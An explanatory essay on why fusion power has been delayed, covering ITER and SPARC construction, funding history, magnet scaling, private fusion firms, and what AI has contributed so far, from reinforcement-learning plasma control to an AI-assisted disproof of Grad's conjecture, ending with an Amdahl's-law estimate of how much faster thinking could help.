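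Lidsky's answer was to pursue fuels that release few neutrons. American companies such as TAE Technologies and Helion Energy have taken that route. Fusing hydrogen with boron, or deuterium with helium-3, releases almost all the energy in charged particles, which would avoid most of the neutron damage. Helion also intends to draw electricity directly from the plasma as it pushes against a magnetic field, so it would not need a steam turbine.

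However, these fuels are far harder to ignite than D-T, as the Lawson criteria show. They also still heat the reactor walls. D-T neutrons deposit their energy through the depth of a blanket, whereas charged particles and X-rays deposit theirs on surfaces unless the machine captures it first. Helium-3 is scarce, and most of the present supply comes from decaying tritium. A plant could make its own helium-3 by fusing deuterium with deuterium, but about half of those reactions release a neutron.

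## ITER and SPARC: the time and money needed to build the next machine

No tokamak has yet held a burning plasma, one in which fusion supplies more than half of the heating. Because helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy, a burning plasma needs a scientific gain (Q) above 5, and JET's best was 0.67. Two tokamaks under construction are planned to reach a Q of 10 or more. The European Union and six countries outside it are building ITER in southern France. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building SPARC near Boston.

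### ITER's schedule since the 1980s

ITER began as Cold War diplomacy. An international design study, begun in 1979, was already under way when the physicist Evgeny Velikhov persuaded Mikhail Gorbachev that a joint fusion project could ease tensions with the West. By 1997 the partners had designed a reactor that would ignite and produce 1,500 megawatts. Japan then asked for a three-year delay, and the United States left. The remaining partners cut the ring's radius from 8.1 metres to 6.2, gave up ignition and settled for 500 megawatts at a Q of 10.

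| Year | Event | Planned start | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | The Soviet Union, the United States, Europe and Japan agree to design ITER | | |
| 1997 | 1,500-megawatt design | 2008 | $10 billion |
| 1998 | The United States leaves | | |
| 2001 | 500-megawatt design | | $5 billion |
| 2003 | The United States returns; China and South Korea join | | |
| 2006 | Members agree to build it | 2016 or 2018 | |
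| 2016 | New schedule | 2025, with D-T fuel in 2035 | |
| 2024 | New schedule | 2034, with D-T fuel in 2039 | €5 billion more |

IFP gives 2016 as the first target date after the 2006 agreement, while World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives 2018. ITER's total cost is also uncertain, because members mostly contribute finished parts instead of money. The usual figure is about €22 billion, but IFP thinks the true cost is probably far higher.

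ITER's start was ten years away in 2006, nine years away in 2016, and ten years away again in 2024, but these dates refer to different milestones. The start planned for 2025 was a brief test with hydrogen at 1/150 of the full plasma current, to be followed by four more rounds of assembly and operation. Under the current schedule, described in ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), the crew will skip this test and install the divertor and other internal parts first, so that research can begin as soon as the machine runs. Full magnetic energy has slipped by three years, from 2033 to 2036, and D-T operation by four. The decade-long delay reported in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* is much larger because it is counted from the abandoned test.

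Construction has gone well under the 2024 schedule. On 25 and 26 November 2026, the crew lowered the seventh of the nine modules that make up the ring, a load of nearly 1,400 tonnes including the lifting gear. According to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), the module had to fit between two already in place, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. The last two should be in by mid-2027, about six months early. Welders must then join the nine sections into one airtight vessel.

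ITER will not generate electricity. A 40 percent efficient turbine would turn its 500 megawatts of heat into 200 megawatts of electricity, less than the 300 megawatts that World Nuclear News suggests the machine may draw in addition to the plasma heating.

### What delayed ITER

ITER's delay had several overlapping causes, and nobody has published an estimate of how many years each one added. In its 2024 statement, ITER attributed the delay to Covid-19, first-of-a-kind components, poor quality control and optimistic planning. Slides by Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, add late deliveries and trouble with the regulator, and neither source lists plasma physics as a cause.

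The edges of some sections of ITER's vessel were the wrong shape to weld together. Workers built up the edges with weld metal, much of it by hand, then cut them to shape with portable milling machines developed for the job (Barabaschi, 2025, *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*). Inspectors also found three leaks in a thermal shield, one of the panels that protect the cold magnets from heat. Corrosion had cracked the cooling pipes, and repair crews had to replace them completely. The assembly crew had lowered a first module into the pit in 2022 and had to lift it out again. The crew resumed work on the modules in September 2024.

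**Divided procurement.** Each ITER member wants its own industry to learn how to build fusion machines, so several members often share the work on one component. Europe and Japan split the 19 main coils. For the divertor, Japan makes the outer targets, Europe the inner targets and Russia the domes, and a Chinese group assembles them. South Korea was to make two of the nine vacuum vessel sections and Europe seven, but in 2016 Korea took over two of Europe's. *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the last European section was not ready until October 2026.

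Some of the time would have been necessary under any management. The strongest coils use niobium-tin, a superconductor of which the whole world made about 15 tonnes a year. ITER needed almost 700 tonnes, which would have taken

700 / 15 ≈ 47 years

at that rate. Nine suppliers expanded production to as much as 100 tonnes a year and finished in about eight years. Producing all of ITER's superconducting magnets took about seventeen. A better designer might have needed less niobium-tin, but somebody would still have had to build the factories.

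**Licensing.** ITER will contain radioactive tritium, so it needs approval from the French nuclear safety authority. Its vessel is the first safety barrier. The authority briefly stopped assembly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding. Assembly would probably have stopped anyway, because the faults were discovered around the same time.

The nine years between the 1997 design and the agreement to build are the clearest case of delay caused mainly by politics rather than engineering. The partners spent them negotiating, redesigning the machine to cut its cost, and arguing over whether to put it in France or Japan.

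### Is fusion late because nobody paid for it?

Many fusion researchers blame the delay on a lack of money, and their main evidence is a 1976 US government plan. It set out five possible programmes, called Logics, each with a different level of spending. Most would have followed Princeton's TFTR, then under construction, with a machine to test ignition, an experimental power reactor and finally a demonstration plant.

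| Programme | Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Funding stays level | No date |
| Logic II | Moderate | 2005 |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 |
| Logic V | Maximum useful effort | 1990 |

People now call the Logic I budget line "fusion never". American spending peaked at $468.5 million in 1984 and has since stayed below that line, according to IFP. Consumer prices rose by about 70 percent between 1977 and 1984, so the 1984 peak bought less than the $316 million that Congress provided in 1977.

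Oil prices fell by almost 70 percent between 1981 and 1986, and the Reagan administration thought private companies should develop new reactors. Congress had passed a law in 1980 calling for a demonstration reactor by 2000, but never provided the money. The government then cancelled one machine after another:

- The Mirror Fusion Test Facility in California closed the day after its builders finished it, and never ran an experiment.
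- The Compact Ignition Tokamak, the intended successor to TFTR, ended in 1990.
- A smaller replacement, the Burning Plasma Experiment, ended in 1991.
- A still smaller one, the Tokamak Physics Experiment, ended when Congress cut the fusion budget by $100 million in 1996.

The planners had made their dates of 1990 to 2005 conditional on funding they never received, so the missed dates show neither that the planners were wrong nor that the funding would have been enough.

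The planners of 1976 did not know how well a large, strongly heated tokamak would hold its heat. To have a demonstration plant in 1990, they would have needed a design for an ignition machine by about 1980, but physicists did not discover H-mode until 1982. By the simple estimate used earlier for ITER, a machine designed for a Q of 10 reaches only about 1.5 without H-mode, because it holds its heat about half as long. Physicists also identified the limits on pressure and density in the 1980s.

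Projects that were funded missed their targets too. Robert Hirsch, who ran the American programme in the 1970s, wanted breakeven within ten years. Governments paid for TFTR and JET to achieve it, but neither did. In the early 1980s the world spent nearly $1.3 billion a year on fusion and had some 300 experimental devices. American spending on laser fusion nearly tripled between 1995 and 1999, from $177 million to $508 million, because weapons designers wanted the National Ignition Facility. Even with that money, the facility achieved ignition ten years late.

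IFP calls it surprising that fusion kept its funding for so long. Most successful technologies improve enormously when they are new. The first fission reactor produced half a watt in 1942, and twelve years later submarine reactors produced 10 million watts. Investors would have abandoned fusion in the 1950s, when plasmas proved hard to confine.

The utilities that would have to buy fusion plants never pressed hard for them. In 1994 a panel from the American utilities' research institute said utilities would need a clear cost advantage, public acceptance and simple regulation. Lawrence Lidsky had already argued that deuterium-tritium plants would have problems with cost and reliability. But utilities rarely pay for anything decades from sale, so their lack of interest is better evidence about the likely cost of fusion power than about whether a plant could work.

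A lack of money seems to be a good explanation for the delay in testing a burning plasma. The Compact Ignition Tokamak would have used strong copper magnets, which engineers already knew how to build, and could have run this test around the end of the 1990s. ITER is scheduled to begin using D-T fuel in 2039. Money explains the delay in building a power plant less well, because nobody had tested a plant's walls or tritium supply, and more plasma machines would not have done so. SPARC's magnets could not have been built in 1976 on any budget, because physicists discovered the first of the superconductors they depend on in 1986, and manufacturers needed decades more to turn them into long, reliable tape.

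### Why stronger magnets allow a smaller machine

The fusion power from each cubic metre of D-T plasma is

n²⟨σv⟩E / 4,

where E is the full 17.6 MeV from each reaction. The plasma's pressure is p = 2nT, counting both nuclei and electrons. Replacing n with p/2T gives

power density = p²⟨σv⟩E / 16T².

At a given temperature, power density rises as the square of the pressure. Doubling the pressure therefore gives the same power from a quarter of the volume, according to a CFS physicist quoted in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026).

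The magnetic field limits the pressure. Beta is the plasma's pressure as a fraction of the field's pressure, B²/2μ₀, so

p = beta × B² / 2μ₀.

By the Troyon limit, the highest safe beta is proportional to I/aB, where I is the plasma current and a the plasma's radius. Physicists call beta divided by I/aB the normalised pressure. The current has its own limit, which for a fixed safety factor q is

I = 2πa²B / μ₀Rq, so that I/aB = 2πa / μ₀Rq.

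The field has dropped out of the right-hand side. Two tokamaks with the same shape, safety factor and normalised pressure therefore have the same beta, whatever their fields. Pressure then rises as B², and

power density ∝ B⁴.

Doubling the field gives sixteen times the power from the same volume. SPARC's field is 12.2 teslas and ITER's is 5.3, so this rule alone gives a ratio of

(12.2 / 5.3)⁴ ≈ 28.

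SPARC's designers do not intend to use all the power density that its pressure limit would allow. They expect 50 to 100 megawatts from about 20 cubic metres of plasma, or 2.5 to 5 megawatts per cubic metre, which is four to eight times ITER's figure. They leave the rest as a safety margin, so SPARC will run much further below its pressure limit than ITER.

A smaller ring loses heat faster. The scaling law used for ITER gives SPARC's published design a confinement time of about 0.7 seconds, a fifth of ITER's. SPARC makes up most of the difference with a plasma three to four times as dense. IFP puts SPARC's planned triple product at about 80 percent of ITER's, though its ring has less than a third of the radius.

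Engineers have known for decades that stronger fields would help, but the field at the coils has to be much stronger than in the plasma, because it weakens with distance from the ring's central axis. ITER's coils must withstand 11.8 teslas to produce 5.3 teslas in the middle of the plasma, and their niobium-tin superconductor carries much less current in stronger fields. The newer high-temperature superconductors, thin tapes containing a copper oxide compound, carry large currents at more than 20 teslas. Despite the name, magnets made from them still run at about −253°C. The field at SPARC's coils will reach about 23 teslas, so the magnetic pressure on them will be nearly four times that on ITER's, and they need a lot of steel to hold them together.

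### SPARC in late 2026

CFS tested the magnets first because outside physicists doubted them most. A large prototype coil worked in 2021, which helped the company raise $1.8 billion. A second prototype, for the coils that drive the plasma current, worked in 2024. Shankland (2026) reports in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that by August 2026 the company had tested 13 of the 18 main production magnets SPARC needs and found the 13 nearly identical.

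That month the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the machine was about 80 percent complete, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026). CFS said it would start operating SPARC "in coming months" and was still building it on 30 September. In 2021 it had planned to start operating the machine in 2025.

SPARC's first aim is a Q above 1, and Shankland describes two routes to it. SPARC could run in H-mode at a lower field, which would make the heating threshold easier to reach, or in L-mode at its full field. L-mode would still give a Q of about 1.5 by the estimate above, but a Q of 10 almost certainly requires H-mode.

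SPARC has avoided several of ITER's problems. One company, CFS, designs it, makes the magnets and assembles the machine on the same site. American regulators decided in 2023 to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like fission reactors. CFS has raised $4 billion in total, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). That is under a fifth of ITER's usual cost figure, and it also covers work on a power plant. But the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of private enterprise, because SPARC relies on confinement measurements from decades of publicly funded tokamaks. Several of its designers worked on one of them, Alcator C-Mod at MIT, which set a pressure record on its last day in 2016.

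SPARC also has a narrower purpose. ITER should hold its plasma for 400 seconds and test small sections of tritium-breeding blanket. SPARC's pulses will last about ten seconds, and it will neither breed tritium nor make electricity. CFS leaves those tasks to ARC, a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia that it promises for the early 2030s. IFMIF-DONES, the neutron source under construction in Spain, should reach full power only in 2034. If both keep to schedule, ARC will start up before then, and its operators will have to learn how long its walls last by running the plant.

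### Helion, General Fusion and BEST

Helion Energy, in Washington state, fires two rings of plasma at each other and squeezes them with magnets. In February 2026 it announced that Polaris, its seventh machine, had reached 150 million degrees and fused deuterium with tritium. By the Lawson criteria, a high temperature alone is weak evidence of energy gain. Helion has promised to supply Microsoft with electricity from a 50-megawatt plant in 2028, a much earlier date than most of its rivals have given.

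General Fusion, a Canadian company, crushes a magnetised plasma inside a collapsing cylinder of lithium. Its LM26 machine began making plasmas in 2025 and has compressed some of them. The company hopes to heat the plasma to 1 keV, then 10 keV, and eventually to reach the density and confinement that breakeven requires. It ran short of money in 2025 and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

BEST, a tokamak under construction in Hefei, in eastern China, is between SPARC and ITER in size. Its builders installed the 400-tonne base in October 2025 and aim to finish in 2027. They plan to produce a burning plasma, and to demonstrate electricity generation by about 2030. In 2024 the head of the American government's fusion programme estimated that China was spending about $1.5 billion a year on fusion, roughly twice the American budget.

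### What companies expect, and how past forecasts turned out

Lack of money is becoming a weaker explanation for the absence of fusion power. *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports on an industry survey published in July. The $4.5 billion increase is about three times the American fusion budget of 1984 in today's money. CFS says its $4 billion is about 30 percent of all the capital the industry has raised, which implies a total of around $13 billion, up from $6.2 billion in 2023.

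In the same survey, about 70 percent of companies still expected private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. These companies know their own machines best, but they also need investors, and a company that expected to take until 2060 would have trouble finding any. Comparing their forecasts with past ones is a useful check.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Spitzer's prototype reactor at 100 million degrees within about a decade | Ran on time, at about 1 million degrees |
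| Early 1970s | Magnetic breakeven within ten years | Not yet achieved |
| 1976 | American demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005, if funded | Not funded |
| 1990s | National Ignition Facility complete in 2002 | Complete in 2009 |
| 2006 | ITER running in 2016 | Now planned for 2034 |
| 2009 | Laser ignition by September 2012 | December 2022 |
| 2021 | SPARC running in 2025 | Still under construction in September 2026 |
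| 2021 | General Fusion demonstration plant in England running in 2025 | Not built |

The list overrepresents failures, because people remember them. Tokamak builders have also had successes, such as the Soviet team's accurate prediction of the confinement time in T-10. The errors on the list concern construction time, plasma behavior, or both. Spitzer correctly predicted how long his machine would take to build, but not how its plasma would behave. The National Ignition Facility's planners were wrong about both. ITER's construction schedule was wrong, and predictions of its plasma behavior remain untested because it has not yet produced plasma.

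A crude correction is to multiply the time left on the companies' schedules by the factor by which earlier projects overran. The National Ignition Facility took twelve years to build instead of five, and ITER will have taken 28 years from agreement to first operation instead of ten, so each took between two and three times as long as planned. CFS expects ARC to start up in about six years, which would become 2040 to 2043 with overruns like those. SPARC's delay has been much smaller so far. If it starts in early 2027, it will have taken about 40 percent longer than CFS expected in 2021, and the same percentage delay would put ARC's first electricity at around 2034.

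## What AI has added to fusion research so far

AI systems now control some tokamak plasmas, substitute for slow simulations and help to prove theorems about magnetic fields. The clearest gains have come in work that a computer can do or check by itself, while work that depends on a new machine has mostly had to wait until it is built.

### Shaping plasmas on TCV

Changing the shape of a tokamak's plasma can improve its confinement or spread its exhaust over more of the wall. For each new shape, engineers normally have to calculate the coil currents in advance, then design separate controllers to correct the plasma's position, current and shape without interfering with one another. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced the precalculated currents and separate controllers with a single neural network on TCV,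 a tokamak in Lausanne with 19 control coils.

The team, from EPFL and the AI company DeepMind, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. A designer first wrote a scoring rule for the plasma's desired shape, position and current. The network trained on 5,000 parallel copies of a simulator of the coils and plasma, usually for one to three days. The team varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance at random between runs, so that the network would not depend on exact values, and added the delays and noise of TCV's sensors to the simulator.

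They then ran the network on TCV with no further training. It read about 90 magnetic measurements 10,000 times a second, and had 50 millionths of a second each time to choose a voltage for every coil. In the first test, the plasma's edge was typically within 0.75 centimetres of its target, against a goal of 2 centimetres, and the current was within half a percent of its target. A harder test used a tall, narrow plasma, which holds its heat better but tends to drift up or down. Without correction, any drift would have grown almost threefold every 0.7 milliseconds, and the network could make only seven corrections in that time. The method also produced a shape planned for ITER, and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

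This result speeds up the design of controllers, though Degrave and colleagues do not say how much time it saves. They think existing methods could probably have held the twin plasmas too, with far more work. The simulation was also fairly easy, because it had to calculate the balance between magnetic forces and plasma pressure, which physicists have understood since the 1950s, but not how heat leaks out.

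The first networks left small persistent errors. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), by a team from the same two institutions, reports up to 65 percent better shape accuracy in simulation and training at least three times as fast, and describes tests of the improved controllers on TCV. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites similar work for three Chinese machines, some of it only in simulation. Learned control is not yet in everyday use. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shapes on TCV with a related method but leaves routine operation to future work.

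### Avoiding tearing instabilities on DIII-D

A plasma with the right shape can still become unstable inside. In a tearing instability, electrical resistance lets magnetic field lines break and reconnect into "islands", which spoil the confinement. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) calls tearing instability the leading cause of disruptions, and ITER's standard operating conditions are especially prone to it.

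Physics simulations of tearing are too slow to use during a shot. The team instead trained a neural network on past DIII-D shots to estimate the risk of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. They then trained a second network, the controller, by letting it practise against the first. Its score was

β if T < k, and k − T otherwise,

where β is the normalised pressure, T is the predicted risk on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is a limit the team chose. The best strategy is to raise the pressure as far as possible without letting the risk reach the limit. The controller could change the total power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma's upper half.

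The team tested it on DIII-D under conditions resembling ITER's.

| Shot | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, normalised pressure 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, normalised pressure 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 |
| 193277 | AI, risk limit 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |
| 193280 | AI, risk limit 0.5 | Lasted to the planned end |
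| 193281 | AI, risk limit 0.7 | Lasted to the planned end |
| 193282 | AI, with added radio-wave heating | Disruption after an unrelated loss of plasma current |

The most cautious setting failed because the training had left out the minimum beam power that operators had set to keep the plasma in H-mode. The prediction network detected the danger 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but the beams were already at that minimum, so the controller could not reduce their power further.

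Before the team switched the controller on, every shot in the session except 193266 had disrupted, and afterwards only two did. This is good evidence that the method can work, but it comes from very few shots, and Seo and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They also tested the controller on 1,000 plasma states from past experiments, and it lowered the predicted risk in 98.6 percent of the unstable ones. That figure is less persuasive because the predictions came from the same network used to train the controller.

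### Faster simulations, and the SPARC projects

A neural network trained on enough inputs and outputs of a slow turbulence code can imitate it almost instantly. In 2020 Karel van de Plassche and colleagues trained one on 300 million results from QuaLiKiz, a simplified turbulence code. The network forecast temperature and density 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, cutting hours to tens of seconds, and its forecasts differed from the original code's by 1 to 15 percent. In 2025 Fabian Paischer and colleagues built GyroSwin, a network that imitates full turbulence simulations with about a thousandth of the computation.

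A network trained on a simulation code also learns the code's mistakes, so it can match the code and still be wrong about a real plasma. Producing the training data also requires running the slow code many times. The Max Planck group's 2026 simulation of the change from L-mode to H-mode took a supercomputer a year. A network a thousand times as fast could repeat that run in about nine hours, but producing a hundred such runs to train it would take the same computer a century. Learned substitutes therefore help most with calculations that physicists can already run many times, such as trying thousands of settings for a planned experiment.

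CFS, the company building SPARC, intends to use them in roughly this way. Google DeepMind (formerly DeepMind) released TORAX, a fast plasma simulator, in May 2024, according to an updated note in its *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022). In October 2025 it announced that it was working with CFS on SPARC (Google DeepMind, 2025). The partners plan to simulate SPARC's pulses before the machine runs, search for the best settings for net energy, and train controllers. Google has also invested in CFS.

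CFS is building a "digital twin" of SPARC, a detailed computer model of the machine, with the chip maker Nvidia and the engineering company Siemens. CFS said in January 2026 that the twin would compress years of experiments into weeks of computing. According to a Russian news report, Antipov's *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд* (2026), the twin will learn from every pulse and predict the plasma between shots. SPARC has not yet produced a plasma, so nobody can check these predictions against real results.

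Google's charity arm is also funding the use of AI to modernise an older plasma simulation code, as *ANU receives Google funding to boost fusion energy research with AI* (Australian National University, 2026) announced in November 2026. This could save physicists a lot of programming, but the work has only just begun.

### Designing stellarators

Stellarators seem well suited to AI because their performance depends heavily on the shape of the magnetic field, and a computer can test a shape before anyone builds it. But there are a great many possible shapes, and each simulation takes a lot of computation. *ConStellaration* (Cadena, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) provides a large set of candidate plasma shapes with their calculated properties, together with three standard design problems. The team, mostly from the German stellarator company Proxima Fusion, hoped to attract machine-learning researchers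 who lack a background in fusion. Models trained on the data could propose new workable shapes without running the simulations each time.

Claims about AI-designed stellarators have to be judged against the large improvement that conventional computing had already brought. A stellarator confines particles if the strength of its magnetic field has a hidden symmetry, called quasisymmetry, even though the machine itself looks irregular. Landreman and Paul (2022), in *Magnetic Fields with Precise Quasisymmetry for Plasma Confinement*, used standard optimisation to find fields that come far closer to this ideal than physicists had thought possible. In one of them, the departures from quasisymmetry are no stronger than the Earth's magnetic field, or about one part in 20,000 of the stellarator's own field.

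None of the companies' power-plant designs is far enough along to be tested with a plasma. Physics Today (2026) reports that in January Thea Energy became the first of eight companies in an American government programme to complete an early design review.

### General-purpose models and Grad's conjecture

The most striking use of general-purpose AI in fusion so far is on a theoretical question about stellarators. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad conjectured that a plasma can sit in smooth, exact balance on nested magnetic surfaces only if it has a symmetry, such as a tokamak's symmetry around its central axis. He began with surfaces on which every field line closes on itself after a whole number of turns. Force balance puts an extra condition on each closed line. When the twist of the field varies from surface to surface, surfaces with closed lines lie arbitrarily close to all the others,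 and the condition seems to force the pressure to be flat around each one. Stellarators lack such a symmetry, so their designers have had to rely on approximate solutions.

Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor disproved Grad's conjecture in September 2026 (*Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*). They set up the problem in July and wrote a detailed plan for the proof. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two of Anthropic's Claude models to fill in the technical details and write a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The plasma they constructed is not a model for a reactor, because its magnetic field vanishes along the centre line and its field lines only go the short way round the ring.

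The same month, Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, gave much simpler examples, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro had helped to find. The first starts from a known round plasma. As a point moves along any field line in it, the point's coordinates obey

x″ = −x, y″ = −y, z″ = −4z,

the equations of three independent springs. Multiply every x by √(1 + ε) and every y by √(1 − ε), and stretch the field in the same way. The equations stay the same, so the forces still balance, but the plasma is no longer round. In this family each field line goes round the short way exactly twice for every trip the long way. In a second family the twist varies from surface to surface, which is the case that Grad's argument seemed to exclude. Landreman, a stellarator theorist at the University of Maryland, confirmed all the equations by hand.

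Programmers can now test their codes against the formulas' exact answers. Landreman also finds it reassuring that strongly irregular fields with perfect surfaces can exist in principle. But the Wendelstein 7-X stellarator was already working well without them, and nobody yet knows whether an irregular field can have both perfect surfaces and exact quasisymmetry.

In October, news reports credited another model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*, reported that the model had helped to refute the 59-year-old conjecture in a few hours, but the September papers had already refuted it. According to the summary of Qué!'s *Gemini 4 Argon tumba en horas una conjetura de fusión nuclear intacta* (2026), Gemini found candidates for more general solutions, and people verified each step. In November, *Counterexamples to Grad's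 conjecture of any knot type* (2026) extended the refutation to knotted plasmas.

Three mathematicians using AI took only about two months to settle a question that had been open since 1967. A proof in this kind of theory is either right or wrong, and the work requires no experiments on a fusion machine.

### Hotter plasmas and scarce machine time

Tokamak controllers are harder to improve this way because they need examples to learn from. The network that predicted tearing on DIII-D learned from plasmas that had torn. Seo and colleagues point out that even a few disruptions could permanently damage ITER, so it cannot supply many such examples. A controller for ITER will have to learn from smaller machines or simulations, then work on a plasma unlike any in its training data. When Wang and colleagues tested neural networks on confinement data from outside their training range, some predictions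 were badly wrong.

Past data may not be enough even on a familiar machine. Degrave and colleagues considered training on TCV's old shots, but those contained little or no relevant data for new plasma shapes. They could use a simulator instead because the physics they needed was simple enough to calculate quickly. No one has an equally fast and trustworthy simulator for a whole burning plasma.

A burning plasma will also respond less to its controls. In DIII-D, external heaters supply nearly all the heat that doesn't come from the plasma's own current. In ITER at a Q of 10, they will supply a third of the heat, so cutting their output by a tenth would at first reduce the total by only about 3 percent. ITER will have different sensors as well, and Seo's team expects to need new controllers that work with less information.

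Then there is the shortage of experiments. Suppose a tokamak runs on 80 days a year and makes 30 plasmas a day, each lasting five seconds. It produces

80 × 30 × 5 = 12,000 seconds

of plasma, a little over three hours a year, and many research groups have to share it. The DIII-D shots in the table above span just 17 consecutive shot numbers. AI can make better use of this time. A controller that keeps adjusting the plasma tests many decisions in one shot, whereas a conventional experiment often holds its settings fixed and yields a single data point. Simulations can also weed out bad ideas beforehand, although the network that forecast ignition at the National Ignition Facility still needed data from failed shots.

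### What AI companies promise

Leaders of AI companies expect much more. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told *Wired* in 2025 that AI as capable as people could solve "root-node problems", whose solutions open up many others, and gave new energy sources as an example. His colleague Pushmeet Kohli uses the same phrase in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026), which introduces AI's breakthroughs with examples from biology, materials science and mathematics. Beyond SPARC, Google DeepMind wants AI to play a central part in running commercial plants, adapting to conditions as they change.

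These are forecasts about future AI, so the modest results on DIII-D do not refute them. The models that helped with Grad's conjecture were far more capable than anything available when Seo's team ran its experiment, and physicists have barely begun to use such models on tokamak problems. But the physicists who have used AI make narrower claims. Seo's team wants further experiments and fine-tuning before anyone relies on its controller, and Landreman offers his formulas mainly as a contribution to theory and a test for codes. CFS is more optimistic about its digital twin, but it is also raising money to build a power plant. SPARC's first months of operation will fairly test the company's claim if CFS publishes its predictions before the shots.

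## How much of the delay faster thinking could remove

A superintelligence would think faster and better than people, but it would still have to wait for machines to be built and measurements to be made. How much of fusion's delay it could have removed depends on what caused each delay. The last column of the table is a judgement, and most of the delays had several causes.

| Case | Already proved | Still missing | Main cause of delay (judgement) |
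|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1942–1952 | Deuterium nuclei fuse in a beam | A fission trigger, tritium, a workable design | Construction and weak demand, then a missing idea |
| Pinches and stellarators, 1951–1968 | Fusion in beams and bombs | A plasma that stays in place | Unknown physics |
| Tokamaks, 1968–1997 | Confinement well beyond Bohm's formula | Larger machines, a theory of turbulence | Unknown physics, then construction |
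| National Ignition Facility (NIF), 2009–2022 | High gain is feasible when a bomb supplies the X-rays | Clean, round implosions driven by a laser | Unknown physics and the making of targets |
| Burning plasma in a tokamak, since 1997 | A scientific gain (Q) of 0.67 | A bigger machine or stronger magnets | Money, then construction |
| Reactor walls | Steels survive large doses of fission neutrons | Large doses of fusion neutrons | Money so far, irradiation time from now on |
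| Tritium supply | Neutrons make tritium in lithium | A plant that makes its own fuel | Construction, since no such plant exists to test |
| American demonstration plant, planned in 1976 | Larger tokamaks hold heat longer | Nearly everything beyond the plasma | Money and weak demand |

Unknown physics was the main obstacle until about 1970, and construction and money have mattered more since. Some of the physics was hard to compute, but that is not the main cause of the delay in any row. For example, engineers used H-mode for decades before anyone could simulate how it begins.

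### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law began as a rule about computers. Suppose a job takes one unit of time and a fraction f of it can go S times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so the job now takes 1 − f + f/S, and

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S).

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large S becomes. The website of If Anyone Builds It gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which is only 2.5 times as fast, and no vehicle could make it more than three times as fast.

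In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (November 2025), Duraisamy, an engineer who studies turbulence, applied the law to science. He sorts the obstacles to research into deep thought, routine work, experiments, infrastructure and money, and verification and regulation. AI mainly speeds up the first two. He guesses that these make up 90 percent of the difficulty in pure mathematics, which allows a tenfold speed-up, and that AI could address 30 percent in commercial aviation, which allows a speed-up of only 1.4 times. He gives no figure for fusion, writing only that some of the same obstacles might apply, especially if the goal is usable energy, and that things could change once research crosses some threshold.

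Here is the law applied to 70 years of fusion research. The shares are illustrations, not measurements.

| Share of the 70 years that thinking took | Time needed if thinking is 10 times as fast | Time needed if thinking is instant | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 51 years | 49 years | 1.4 |
| 50 percent | 38.5 years | 35 years | 2 |
| 80 percent | 20 years | 14 years | 5 |

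The time saved depends much more on the share of the delay spent thinking than on how fast the AI thinks. If that share were 50 percent, going from thought ten times as fast to instant thought would save another 3.5 years. If it were 80 percent instead of 50, instant thought would save 21 more years.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reaches a similar conclusion about research on a fixed budget. If machines get 1 percent better at their tasks, progress speeds up by 1 percent times the machines' share of the budget. As the machines improve, more of the money goes to the tasks they cannot do, so their share falls and each further improvement speeds up progress less.

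*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed split between the part that can go faster and the part that cannot. In research, that split can change. The years Harwell spent building and running ZETA would count as construction and experiment, but a better theorist might have advised against building it.

### What happens if thought can replace experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this reply in the online supplement to their book. Besides replacing slow tests or running many at once, they suggest combining several tests and separating the results afterwards, which makes sense if experiments take much longer than thinking. They also suggest building equipment that tests faster.

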